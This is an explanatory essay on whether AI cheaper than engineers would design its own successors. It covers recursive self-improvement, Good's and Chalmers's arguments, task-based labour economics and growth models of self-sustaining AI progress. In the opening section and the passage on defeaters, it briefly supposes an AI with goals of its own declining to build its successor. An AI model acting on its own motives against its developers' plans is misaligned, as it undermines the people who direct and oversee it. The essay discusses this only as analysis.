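# Would AI that is cheaper than human engineers design its own successors, and what would be left for engineers to do?

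## What it means for an AI to design its successor

An AI system designs its successor when the system, rather than a human staff, works out what the next generation should be and how to build it. The successor can be a new model, the chips that the model runs on, or both. If each generation designs a better one, the process is called recursive self-improvement (RSI). Scientists and philosophers have argued about the idea since the 1960s, mostly as speculation. The leading AI companies already use their best models to help build the next ones, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which followed a July 2025 workshop of researchers, company staff and policy experts. One of those companies, OpenAI, has announced that it wants a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

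So a company that is planning its next model has a choice about who does the work. It can pay engineers. Or it can pay for the computing that runs AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor, without a person directing each step. Suppose the agents are cheaper. Whether the company would then leave the whole job to them, and what its engineers would do instead, depends on four separate questions:

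- Can AI do the work as well as the engineers?
- Does it pay to let it, once the company has counted the computing and the checking?
- Would the AI choose to build a successor, if the choice were its own?
- May the design go into use without a human signature?

It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to all of them. An agent might pass every test of programming skill and still cost more to run than an engineer's salary. An agent that did the work well and cheaply might, if it had goals of its own, decline to build its replacement. Even if the agent is able and willing, a licensed engineer may still need to seal the drawings for the building that houses the chips.

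### How a new AI system comes about

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers. In training, computers adjust those numbers, often for weeks on thousands of chips, until the model's outputs fit many examples. Machines have always done this arithmetic, while people do the work around it. Until recently, there was no detailed public list of that work. The US Department of Labor's O\*NET database covers about 1,000 occupations and their tasks, but the first task listed for computer research scientists is analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, which covers almost anything an AI engineer does.

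The research group Epoch AI has tried to fill the gap with _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), which breaks down the research and development work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks in six categories. Envisioning's _O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), a glossary entry on the scheme, lists the categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyse and Communicate.

Suppose a team suspects that cleaner training data would make the next model better at mathematics. The team has to decide whether to use some of the company's computing to test the idea, when a dozen other ideas also need it. It designs an experiment that trains two small models differing only in their data, and chooses in advance the test that will compare them. Then it writes the data filter, assembles the cleaned dataset and finds the bugs in both.

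Epoch AI divides the Run phase into three parts: monitoring training runs and fixing the ones that go wrong, keeping large clusters of chips working and in use, and keeping finished models available to their users. After the run, the team analyses the scores to judge whether the difference between the two models is real. It then reports the result to colleagues, who decide whether to use the cleaned data for the full-sized model, and the cycle starts again. A new chip goes through a similar cycle, except that a factory has to make it before anyone can use it.

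Build and Run are engineering, Decide and Design call mostly for research judgment, and Communicate involves both. This matches the two main jobs at AI companies. According to Toner and colleagues, research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments and allocate computing, while research engineers write the code, monitor the runs and look for efficiency gains.

The Analyse phase is harder to classify. Toner and colleagues assign the analysis of results to engineers but list the interpretation of unexpected results among scientists' tasks. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counts interpretation as research. The simplest solution is to count producing the measurements as engineering and working out what they mean as judgment.

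The line between engineering and research matters because people have long expected AI to automate research later than engineering. The researchers Epoch AI interviewed for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) thought engineering tasks were easier to automate than generating ideas. Anthropic's 2026 account moves the line somewhat. According to that account, the weak point of current models is choosing goals, in engineering as well as research, since a senior engineer also has to decide what the team should build next quarter.

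Epoch AI's list describes how people now make AI. Its compilers acknowledge that AI systems might skip some of the tasks, such as writing a memo that summarises the main findings, or make progress in ways that look nothing like current practice. Toner and colleagues also point to work that surrounds all six phases, such as raising money, hiring people and buying or renting hardware. An AI could design every part of its successor and still depend on people for this work.

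### Good's argument, step by step

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good set out the argument on which most later discussion rests. Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine would be better at it than people and could design an even better machine. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines. According to the philosopher David Chalmers in *The Singularity* (2010), Good predicted such a machine by 2000.

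This argument contains three claims: AI takes over all the design work (full automation), the systems it designs are better than both itself and anything people would have designed (better successors), and improvement speeds up from one generation to the next (acceleration).

Good defines his machine as one that surpasses people at everything, including both Decide and Build, so full automation follows from his definition. Actual systems have improved unevenly, so Toner and colleagues arrange the work as a ladder, with software and hardware engineering at the bottom, followed by conducting experiments, ideation, and finally strategy and leadership. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmark, or standard test, for the top two rungs, and they warned that little evidence about those rungs might appear until shortly before full automation. If AI stays weak there, the tasks it can't do will limit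 the pace of the rest. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up some parts of a process helps less and less once another part is the bottleneck. People may also continue to have work to do because researchers find that each further advance needs a new kind of contribution that AI cannot yet make.

If AI took over all the design work, a company might get exactly the model that its staff would have made, for less money. The successors would be better only if more capable designers produced more capable designs. Chalmers calls the strong version of this claim the proportionality thesis, meaning that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems, and treats it as the most crucial assumption in the argument. The thesis could fail if human intelligence were already near an upper limit, or if intelligence and design ability were only loosely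 connected. Chalmers finds the limit implausible, since it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach it. On design ability, Chalmers points out that Alan Turing could design a computer and an average person could not, even though the difference in their intelligence is relatively small.

Better successors can arrive without acceleration. Chalmers gives the case in which a 10 per cent gain in intelligence yields a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every successor is better than its designer. But if the gains keep halving, multiplying them together gives

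1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

and an endless line of self-designed systems ends up about 21 per cent better than the system that people built. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, make a related point against Good directly. Full automation of AI research need not lead to an explosion, they argue, because new ideas may become harder to find or because some scarce input, such as computing, may hold back the loop. Their own term is self-sustaining acceleration, which means progress that keeps speeding up although the number of people, the amount of computing and other outside inputs stay fixed. Whether AI development meets that condition is a question for growth models.

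AI progress can also accelerate before AI research is fully automated. Epoch AI notes that an intelligence explosion might start while people still do part of the work, because AI would already be making them much more productive. Anthropic goes further and argues that progress would compound even if its models never acquired good research judgment, because each person would direct far more work than before. Anthropic sells these models, so its estimate deserves some caution, but the argument can be judged on its merits.

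Chalmers shows that one self-amplifying ability is enough for the argument, so the machine need not be better than people at everything. An ability is self-amplifying if its growth brings at least proportionate growth in the power to create systems that have it. Programming skill is a candidate. What would follow outside programming is a separate question that depends on how closely other abilities rise with it.

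Good wrote that the machine "could" design better machines and concluded that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but whether a machine uses that ability also depends on cost, motive and law. Chalmers argues that AI will far surpass people "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Defeaters include shortages of energy or money, an AI that has no inclination to make a successor, and people who use legal, financial or military means to prevent one. Chalmers thought obstacles arising from motives, whether the AI's or ours, were the most likely to stop the process, but he found it far from obvious that any would.

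### Automatable and automated

Cunningham and colleagues call AI research automatable when AI, working on its own, can make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at an equal cost. They add that people might still do the work because of regulation or because companies are slow to change. Likewise, a single task is automatable when AI can do it as well as a person at equal or lower cost, and automated when someone has given it to AI.

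A company may leave an automatable task with its engineers out of habit or distrust, or because it can use the computing power more profitably elsewhere. It may also automate a task that is not automatable in this sense, accepting somewhat worse work because the work is fast and cheap. Grading AI outputs may be an example. Toner and colleagues describe how AI developers use language models at massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions, work that once needed human judgment. A developer might reasonably accept less careful grading because its own staff could read only a small share of the outputs.

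Epoch AI's ratings measure something close to automation in practice. Each task gets a score from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 4, AI completes most of the task while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the output. Epoch AI admits that the scores are quite subjective. The difference between 4 and 5 is largely human supervision and approval, so a task could stay at 4 for years after AI had become good enough for 5, because a rule requires a person to approve the output.

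Much of the disagreement about how far AI has come in designing its successors is about definitions. Toner and colleagues use "automated AI R&D" for any use of AI that speeds up AI research, and by that standard automation is well under way. Anthropic reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote in 2026 that "we are not there yet". Cunningham and colleagues observe that some writers apply the phrase to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost every technology in history. One way around this problem is to use a scale. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reported in October 2026 on a proposal by researchers in China to sort AI systems into five levels of self-improvement, with people leading development at the lower levels and the systems taking over more of it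 at the higher ones.

### Two groups of engineers

"Engineer" covers two different occupations here. Software, machine-learning and chip engineers do nearly all the work in the six phases, and they rarely need a licence. Civil and structural engineers, along with some mechanical and electrical engineers, design bridges, buildings and power systems, where a mistake can kill people. Some of these designs need the seal of a licensed engineer, whom a state or professional body has authorised to take legal responsibility for engineering work. In the United States this is a Professional Engineer (PE), who uses the seal to certify personal control over the design.

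A company building an AI's successor needs licensed engineers mainly for the facilities that house and power it, such as the frame of a new data centre or its electrical supply. Licensing rules generally do not cover the model or the chips. When a person has to approve a code change or the start of a training run, the company has usually made that rule itself and can relax it if approvals become a bottleneck. A builder cannot waive a legal requirement that an engineer seal a drawing. Evidence that AI has taken over programmers' work is therefore, on its own, a poor guide to what structural engineers will be doing.

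## Economic theory: when a cheaper AI replaces an engineer

Where the law requires no licence, a company's choice between engineers and agents depends largely on cost. But "cheaper than an engineer" can mean several things. An agent may cost less per hour than an engineer and still cost more per working piece of code. It may also do most of an engineer's job cheaply but be unable to do the rest.

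### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Most economists who study automation use the task model, in which a job is a bundle of tasks and the employer gives each task to the worker or machine that does it at the lowest cost. Joseph Zeira published an early version in 1998, and Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later developed the form that most current work uses. *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2024) uses the model to explain the main labour-market trends of the last several decades.

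In *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans describes two opposing effects in the model. Machines take over tasks that people used to do (displacement), and innovation creates new tasks in which people have an advantage (reinstatement). For example, an agent might take over writing the data filter for a training experiment, while an engineer takes on the new task of deciding how many agents to run and reading their output.

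The cost that matters is the cost of a piece of work that the employer can accept. That includes failed attempts, checking, and the mistakes that get past the check:

cost per accepted piece = (computing + checking) ÷ share of attempts accepted + average cost of missed errors

The numbers in this example are invented. An engineer takes four hours to fix a bug and costs $200 an hour in pay and overheads. One in a hundred of these fixes hides an error that later costs $10,000 to repair. An agent uses $20 of computing per attempt, and an engineer spends half an hour reading each result. The engineer accepts 60 per cent of attempts, and two in a hundred accepted fixes hide a $10,000 error.

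| | Computing | Engineer's time | Missed errors | Total per accepted fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | none | $800 | $100 | $900 |
| Agent, half an hour of checking | $33 | $167 | $200 | $400 |
| Same, with computing 13 times cheaper | $3 | $167 | $200 | $370 |
| Agent, three hours of checking | $33 | $1,000 | $200 | $1,233 |

When checking takes half an hour, the agent is much cheaper than the engineer. Computing makes up less than a tenth of the agent's cost, so even a 13-fold fall in the price of computing saves only about $30. When the work is hard to check, the agent costs more than the engineer, although it still uses only $20 of computing per attempt.

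How often a person has to check the AI's work also matters. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) treats a job as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, AI can do it with a person checking the output, or AI can do it alone. If AI does several neighbouring steps as one block, a person needs to check only the output of the last step.

Suppose a job has four steps, each attempt at a step takes $20 of computing, and each check costs $100. If an AI agent gets each step right 60 per cent of the time, checking after every step costs an average of $800 per finished job. Checking only at the end costs about $1,390, because all four steps come out right only 13 per cent of the time and the agent has to start again when they don't. If the agent gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, checking only at the end is cheaper, at $274 rather than $533. The two methods cost the same at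 about 72 per cent.

An improvement from 60 to 70 per cent cuts the company's costs by only a seventh, while an improvement from 70 to 90 per cent cuts them by more than half and removes most of the engineer's part in the job. This is why *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* warns against predicting the effect on an occupation from the share of its steps that AI can do.

### What OpenAI spends on agents per researcher

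OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the one public figure for what a leading AI company spends on agents. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of computing a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Over about 230 working days, that is roughly $138,000 and $1.6 million a year. Agents can also work at weekends, and Tunguz, an investor, multiplies the higher daily figure by 365 to get $2.5 million.

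OpenAI did not publish pay figures alongside these, so comparing them with pay requires an assumption about what an engineer costs. If an engineer costs the company $200,000 a year including benefits and overheads, which is plausible for an experienced US software developer, the median agent spending is about 70 per cent of that. If the engineer costs $500,000, which is more realistic at a leading AI company, it is 28 per cent. Spending at the 90th percentile is about eight times the lower cost and three times the higher one. At these prices, heavy users of agents therefore cost far more in computing than they are likely to cost in pay.

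OpenAI valued the computing at API prices, the rates outside developers pay for access to its models. The Rundown AI notes that what the company pays to run the work itself cannot be determined from those rates. *Inside OpenAI's unit economics* (2026) estimates that from August to December 2025 the company took in $6.1 billion and spent $3.2 billion on the computing that served its customers. If the same ratio held for researchers' agents, the median would fall to about $72,000 a year and the 90th percentile to about $840,000. This adjustment is rough because the estimate covers all of OpenAI's products together and is a year old.

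But the bill for chips and electricity may also be the wrong measure of cost. A server that runs a researcher's agents can't at the same time serve customers or train an experimental model. If the servers are full, the cost of using one is the value of whatever else it would have done, which could be higher than the API price. OpenAI gives some evidence that its computing has other good uses. When it restricted work on its newest class of models in August, other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity within the week.

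OpenAI pays the $138,000 on top of a researcher's salary, so it isn't the price of a replacement engineer. The company counts every member of its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, and all of them were still employed when it took the measurements. OpenAI also writes that people still set the research priorities. Evidence of replacement would be the same research done by fewer people, or less hiring than the company would otherwise have done, and spending per researcher measures neither. The spending does show that OpenAI is willing to let its staff use a great deal of computing, so it presumably thinks the agents are of some use.

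### How fast the price is falling

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the price of a given level of AI ability fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. They tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

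The price of an ability falls fastest when the ability is new, by 66 per cent a quarter, and the fall slows to 32 per cent a quarter after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. If prices fell at the average rate, the work that OpenAI's median researcher bought for $600 a day in August 2026 would cost about $46 a day a year later.

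But nobody expects the researcher to keep buying the same work. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of running the most capable models has been rising 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the price of any given level of ability falls, because the newest models do more computing per question. At OpenAI, according to Tunguz, the median researcher's spending was $14 a day in late March and had risen about 40-fold by mid-August. So a company's bill for AI engineering can grow much larger in the same year that an AI engineer becomes much cheaper.

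It is unclear how much of the 13-fold decline carries over to engineering. Benchmarks have answers that a computer can mark, and Roodman and Bye call them an imperfect proxy for market costs. One reader commented on their post that finished work also needs retries, verification and a person to approve it, and predicted that the total cost would fall much more slowly. The bug-fixing example above fits this pattern. In another comment, the economist Nils Lehr asked how much of the decline comes from investors covering AI companies' losses, which would make current prices a poor guide to lasting costs.

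Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, provides some evidence closer to engineering. It compared models on tasks of different lengths, counting only successes that cost less than a set fraction of what a person would cost. The length of task that models could manage doubled about every three months whether the cost limit was strict or loose, so the recent gains have not come merely from spending more. Redwood Research adds that models may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of each length, which would make the comparison too favourable to them. Models that can complete tasks cheaply may still not do acceptable work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 six leading models attempted tasks from Epoch AI's own office, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

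### Comparative advantage

Even if agents overcame their remaining shortcomings and became better than engineers at everything, the company might still employ engineers because of what economists call comparative advantage. Who should do a task depends on how much other work each producer would give up to do it.

Imagine a company with 10 engineers and 10 servers running AI agents. It makes software features, each of which needs one module of code and one review. In a day, a server can write 20 modules or do 4 reviews, and an engineer can write 2 modules or do 2 reviews, so the server is better at both. But a review takes a server as long as writing five modules, while it takes an engineer only as long as writing one.

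| What the engineers do | Features per day |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.3 |
| Write code | 36.7 |
| Review | 50 |

In the best arrangement, the engineers do 20 reviews while the servers write all 50 modules and do the other 30 reviews. The engineers are worth employing because the servers are scarce. An engineer who reviews all day saves the company half a server-day, while one who writes code saves only a tenth. In practice, demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI, although the capacity available for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

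By the same reasoning, there is a ceiling on what an engineer can earn. No company would pay an engineer more for a day's reviewing than the price of the half server-day that would do the same work. If a server-day costs $2,000, the ceiling is $1,000 a day. If the price drops to $200, the ceiling drops to $100, and most engineers would find another job. Comparative advantage guarantees that hiring an engineer makes sense at some wage, but that wage may be too low to live on.

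Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, proves a general version of this result. Restrepo considers an economy in which computers can do all valuable work for some finite amount of computing, and in which the amount of computing keeps growing. The worth of a person's skill is then the computing needed to replicate it. Once AI can do all the essential work, output depends on a simple sum:

output = A × (computing + people × computing that each person saves)

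In the example, A is 3.33 features per server-day, so output is 3.33 × (10 + 10 × 0.5) = 50. If the company buys more servers until it has 1,000, output rises to 3.33 × (1,000 + 5) = 3,350. The engineers still contribute 16.7 features, but their share of the total has fallen from a third to 0.5%. Their pay, measured in features, no longer grows with the company's output.

Restrepo explains why the company eventually has to put computing into reviewing as well, even though that is where engineers have their advantage. Ten engineers can do only 20 reviews a day, so if they did all the reviewing, the company would make only 20 features a day however many servers it bought. Restrepo shows that the same applies to all bottleneck work, which is work that has to expand for output to keep growing. Other work, which Restrepo calls supplementary, may stay with people indefinitely, because the economy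 can grow without more of it. Restrepo lists advancing science and maintaining infrastructure as likely bottlenecks, and hospitality and the arts as supplementary. Building the next generation of AI looks more like the bottleneck examples.

Comparative advantage can also shift between tasks. Suppose a new model reviews ten times faster, so that a server can do 40 reviews a day. The server now gives up only half a module for each review, so the engineers should go back to writing code, the task that agents took from them first. A day of an engineer's work then saves a tenth of a server-day instead of half. Its value in features falls less sharply, from 1.67 to 1.33, because each server also produces more features than before.

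Restrepo's model has a more hopeful side. Total wages never fall below their level before AI, since workers could always form a zone without AI and produce what they used to. An engineer in the example could make one feature a day with no servers at all, so pay measured in features should not fall below that. But this comfort is for workers as a whole. If the company can make 3,350 features a day, each one may sell for very little, and software engineers whose pay is worth one feature would be much poorer while workers elsewhere gained. Restrepo also notes that the argument fails if AI competes with people for some other scarce resource, such as land or energy. (Restrepo discloses a seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.)

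The example leaves out the time spent handing work back and forth. An engineer who reviews a module has to understand it first. If that takes half the day, the engineer does one review instead of two and is worth half as much. Agents that write and review in one block avoid the handover, so a company might drop the engineers even when the simple comparison favours keeping them.

### Weak links

So far, engineers have been valuable only because they save computing. They are worth much more as long as only they can do some necessary part of the work. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls such parts weak links. Jones points out that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones also observes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive.

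Economists disagree with many AI executives about how much this matters. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between their forecasts to this disagreement.

The version of the argument most relevant to an engineer's job is the O-ring theory, which the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993 and named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. When a product needs many steps to go well, the qualities of the steps multiply, so one bad step can ruin the whole product. In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), Gans and Goldfarb apply this to a worker with a fixed amount of time. When machines take over some tasks, the worker can spend longer on the rest and do them better. They call this the focus mechanism.

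Suppose an engineer's project has four tasks: designing an experiment, writing the code, running it and interpreting the results. The project's value is the product of the quality of each task, and quality is proportional to the time the engineer spends. With two hours on each task, every quality is 1, so the project's value is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If a machine writes the code at quality 1, the engineer has 2 hours 40 minutes for each of the other tasks, and the value rises to 4/3 × 4/3 × 4/3 ≈ 2.37. The table gives the project's value for machines of different quality.

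| Tasks the machine does | Machine quality 0.5 | Machine quality 1 | Machine quality 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.19 | 2.37 | 11.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 4 | 500 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 1 | 625 |

If a machine does each task as well as the engineer used to, automating three of the four tasks makes the project four times as valuable, because the engineer can spend the whole day on the remaining one. Automating all four leaves the project no more valuable than before. Automating the last task therefore makes sense only if the machine's quality on it is above 4, the quality an engineer achieves with a whole day, or close enough to 4 that the saved salary makes up the difference. Automating the other three raises the project's value even if the machine is worse than the engineer was, as long as its quality is above 0.63. Automating most of a job can therefore raise the value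 of the rest, and with it the engineer's pay.

The protection ends when the machine is good enough at the last task. In the right-hand column, keeping an engineer lowers the value of the project from 625 to 500, even before salary is counted. The protection is also weaker if extra time helps only a little. An engineer who has eight hours to interpret an experiment instead of two may do it only 1.5 times as well. Automating the other three tasks then makes the project worth 1.5 instead of 4, and a machine of quality 1.5 is enough to replace the engineer. Extra time probably helps an engineer interpret a surprising result but probably doesn't help them approve a finished run, so it matters a great deal to an engineer which task is left.

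Pay also depends on whether automation removes the expert part of a job or the routine part, a distinction Gans draws from work by David Autor and Neil Thompson. If agents take over the routine coding and leave engineers the judgment about experiments, fewer people will qualify for the job, and those who do may earn more. If agents take over the design and leave someone to watch the runs, many more people could do the job, for less money.

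Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that when engineers become more productive, the number a company keeps depends on demand for their work. If each engineer gets four times as much done and the company wants the same number of experiments, it needs a quarter of the engineers. It keeps them all only if it wants at least four times as many experiments. AI companies seem to want many more experiments, but every experiment also needs chips, so a chip shortage can limit the demand for engineers even when ideas are plentiful.

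Companies also have a reason to get rid of weak links. Suppose agents and engineers each account for half of a project that costs $100. If the agents' half becomes 13 times cheaper in a year and the engineers' half costs the same, the project then costs about $54, and the engineers account for 93 per cent of it. Any further large saving has to come from their tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find a slower version of this in US history, where machines' productivity on individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers'. They conclude that the main benefit of automating a task comes from replacing slowly improving people with fast-improving machines.

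Imas adds that the incentive to automate is strongest for the last task. Suppose a company employs 100 engineers at $500,000 a year each, and automating any one of their 20 tasks would cost $10 million. Automating the first task frees a twentieth of their time, worth $2.5 million a year, which the company may not be able to turn into savings. Automating the last one saves the whole $50 million a year. A reader of Imas's essay pointed out that such jobs could grow steadily more valuable and then suddenly disappear.

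Restrepo reaches a similar conclusion about pay. People earn a scarcity premium while only they can do a bottleneck task, and they lose it when AI can do the last task that their skills are good for. If a shortage of computing was holding automation back, wages adjust gradually as more chips arrive, but if the limit was AI's ability, wages drop as soon as AI gains that ability. Both constraints are present at AI companies, but one researcher's agent spending rose 40-fold in under five months, much faster than computing capacity grew. That suggests ability has been the tighter limit on engineering work, so engineers whose last distinctive task falls to AI may get little warning.

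## Growth models and forecasts: whether AI that improves AI would speed up

How soon AI can take over the last task that only engineers can do depends partly on whether AI speeds up its own development. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that similar feedback already exists in chip design, where better chips run better design tools. Whether development speeds up depends on how strong the feedback is. Economists measure this with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input changes by 1 per cent.

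### From better algorithms to faster discovery

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that Jones published in 1995, in which the pace of discovery depends on how many researchers there are and on what they have already discovered. They apply it to algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the computing needed to train an AI model to a given level of ability. By 2026, training a model to predict text as well as GPT-2 took about 700 times less computing than it had in 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2.

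Here A is algorithmic efficiency, and Ȧ is the amount researchers add to it each year. Earlier discoveries give researchers better tools, which raises Ȧ. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, which lowers it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, which a company can do only once.

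Suppose A rises by 10 per cent and, with the same number of researchers, Ȧ, the amount added each year, rises by 5 per cent. The elasticity is then 0.5, and the growth rate falls because Ȧ has risen by a smaller proportion than A. Without extra researchers, the growth rate rises only if the elasticity is above 1. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the elasticity has been well below 1, and steady progress has taken more and more researchers. Studies of software and AI algorithms have also found the elasticity too low for progress to accelerate by itself.

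AI adds another route. With a better algorithm, the same training run produces a more capable model, which then helps researchers find the next improvement. The strength of this loop is the product of two elasticities: the response of capability (C) to algorithmic efficiency, and the response of the pace of discovery to capability. Adding the effect of past discoveries gives the total elasticity. Acceleration is self-sustaining if

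ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

where ε(Ȧ, A) is the percentage change in Ȧ when A rises by 1 per cent, and so on.

The table uses invented numbers. Past discoveries contribute 0.5 in every row, and the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes a year.

| Strength of the AI loop | Total elasticity | Progress | Tenth doubling takes | All ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | Fades | 23 years | 75 years |
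| 0.3 | 0.8 | Fades | 3.5 years | 20 years |
| 0.5 | 1 | Stays steady | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | Accelerates | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

A loop of strength 0.3 is not self-sustaining, but it takes 55 years off the time needed for ten doublings. So AI can be extremely useful to the people who build it without setting off an acceleration. In the last row, doubling times shorten so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years. Cunningham and colleagues call this case, in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time, an "intelligence explosion". No real system can reach infinite capability, so one of the elasticities would have to fall at some point.

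### How strong the loop is now

Nobody can observe these elasticities directly, so Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into a product of three quantities that companies could in principle measure:

return to research × capability response × research response > 1

The return to research is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If growth has been steady, the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and chips of the leading companies, which gives a return of about 1.

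The capability response is about 6.5, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's overall score for a model's ability across benchmarks. Models gain about 4.5 points on the index each time their training compute doubles. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same number of points.

The remaining factor is the research response, which is how much research effort rises with each point on the index. For the product to exceed 1, the response has to be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent per point. At that threshold, a doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points to the index, which roughly doubles research effort. With a return of 1, that is just enough to double efficiency again.

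The estimate of the actual figure is rough. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold uplift. That works out to about 9 per cent per point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4). On this estimate, the loop has a strength of about 0.6 (0.09 × 6.5), and progress would fade without growth in outside inputs.

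Even 9 per cent may be too high. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions. Research also depends on chips, so total research effort rises by less than staff uplift. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts salaries at a third of the cost of developing a model. If that is right, and each input matters in proportion to its cost, a fourfold uplift for staff raises total research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3 per cent per point.

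But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the response has probably been rising. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They therefore conclude that the loop is getting stronger but does not yet sustain itself.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and using another of them in place of tripling gives very different results.

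| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Threshold per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training, small runs | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training, largest runs | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | Initial training (used in the calibration) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All software improvements | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | All software improvements, 2026 estimate | 2.1 | 7% |

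In the last row the threshold is below 9 per cent, so the same uplift figure would imply a self-sustaining loop. An error in the estimate of research effort could instead raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has therefore grown faster than threefold a year, the return is below 1 and the threshold is above 15 per cent.

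The weakest input is the research response, for which Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence. They also found no public data on how companies divide research spending between staff, experiments and agents. They consider the capability response the best-measured input. Their result is therefore more useful as a list of what companies should measure than as an answer to whether AI progress would speed up. OpenAI's record of how well its base models predict text, published in November 2026, may already change the numbers.

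### Doing more tasks and doing them cheaply

Treating research effort as a single quantity oddly implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In the standard model, some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford.

Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. AI can become able to do a larger share of research tasks, and it can do more work per chip on the tasks it already does. If only the work per chip improves, the tasks that still need people become the bottleneck. If only the share of tasks grows, the same amount of AI labour is spread over more tasks. For progress to sustain itself, both have to improve fast enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

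Tadepalli measures each with a return that has to exceed 1 for progress to speed up. Work per chip has grown about 2.5-fold a year and company staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07. That is barely enough, and it counts only staff as research effort. Chips have increased faster than staff, so counting them too would probably push the return below 1.

The return for the share of tasks is much higher, at 3.45. This estimate relies on METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates from the lengths of 96 test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. After three doublings, about 6 per cent of the initial amount would still need people.

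This calculation assumes that a task's difficulty for AI depends only on its length. But a researcher may need only ten minutes to decide which experiment should get the company's chips, and that decision may still be beyond an agent that can write code for a week. If much of the remaining work is like this, longer time horizons won't help much in predicting when AI will do it.

To allow for errors in the data, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. Progress was self-sustaining in 49 per cent of them. In another 37 per cent, only growth in work per chip was too slow for this. Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on the choice of ranges. Growth in work per chip accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs together. Progress was self-sustaining in none of the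 simulations in the slowest fifth for this growth, and in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

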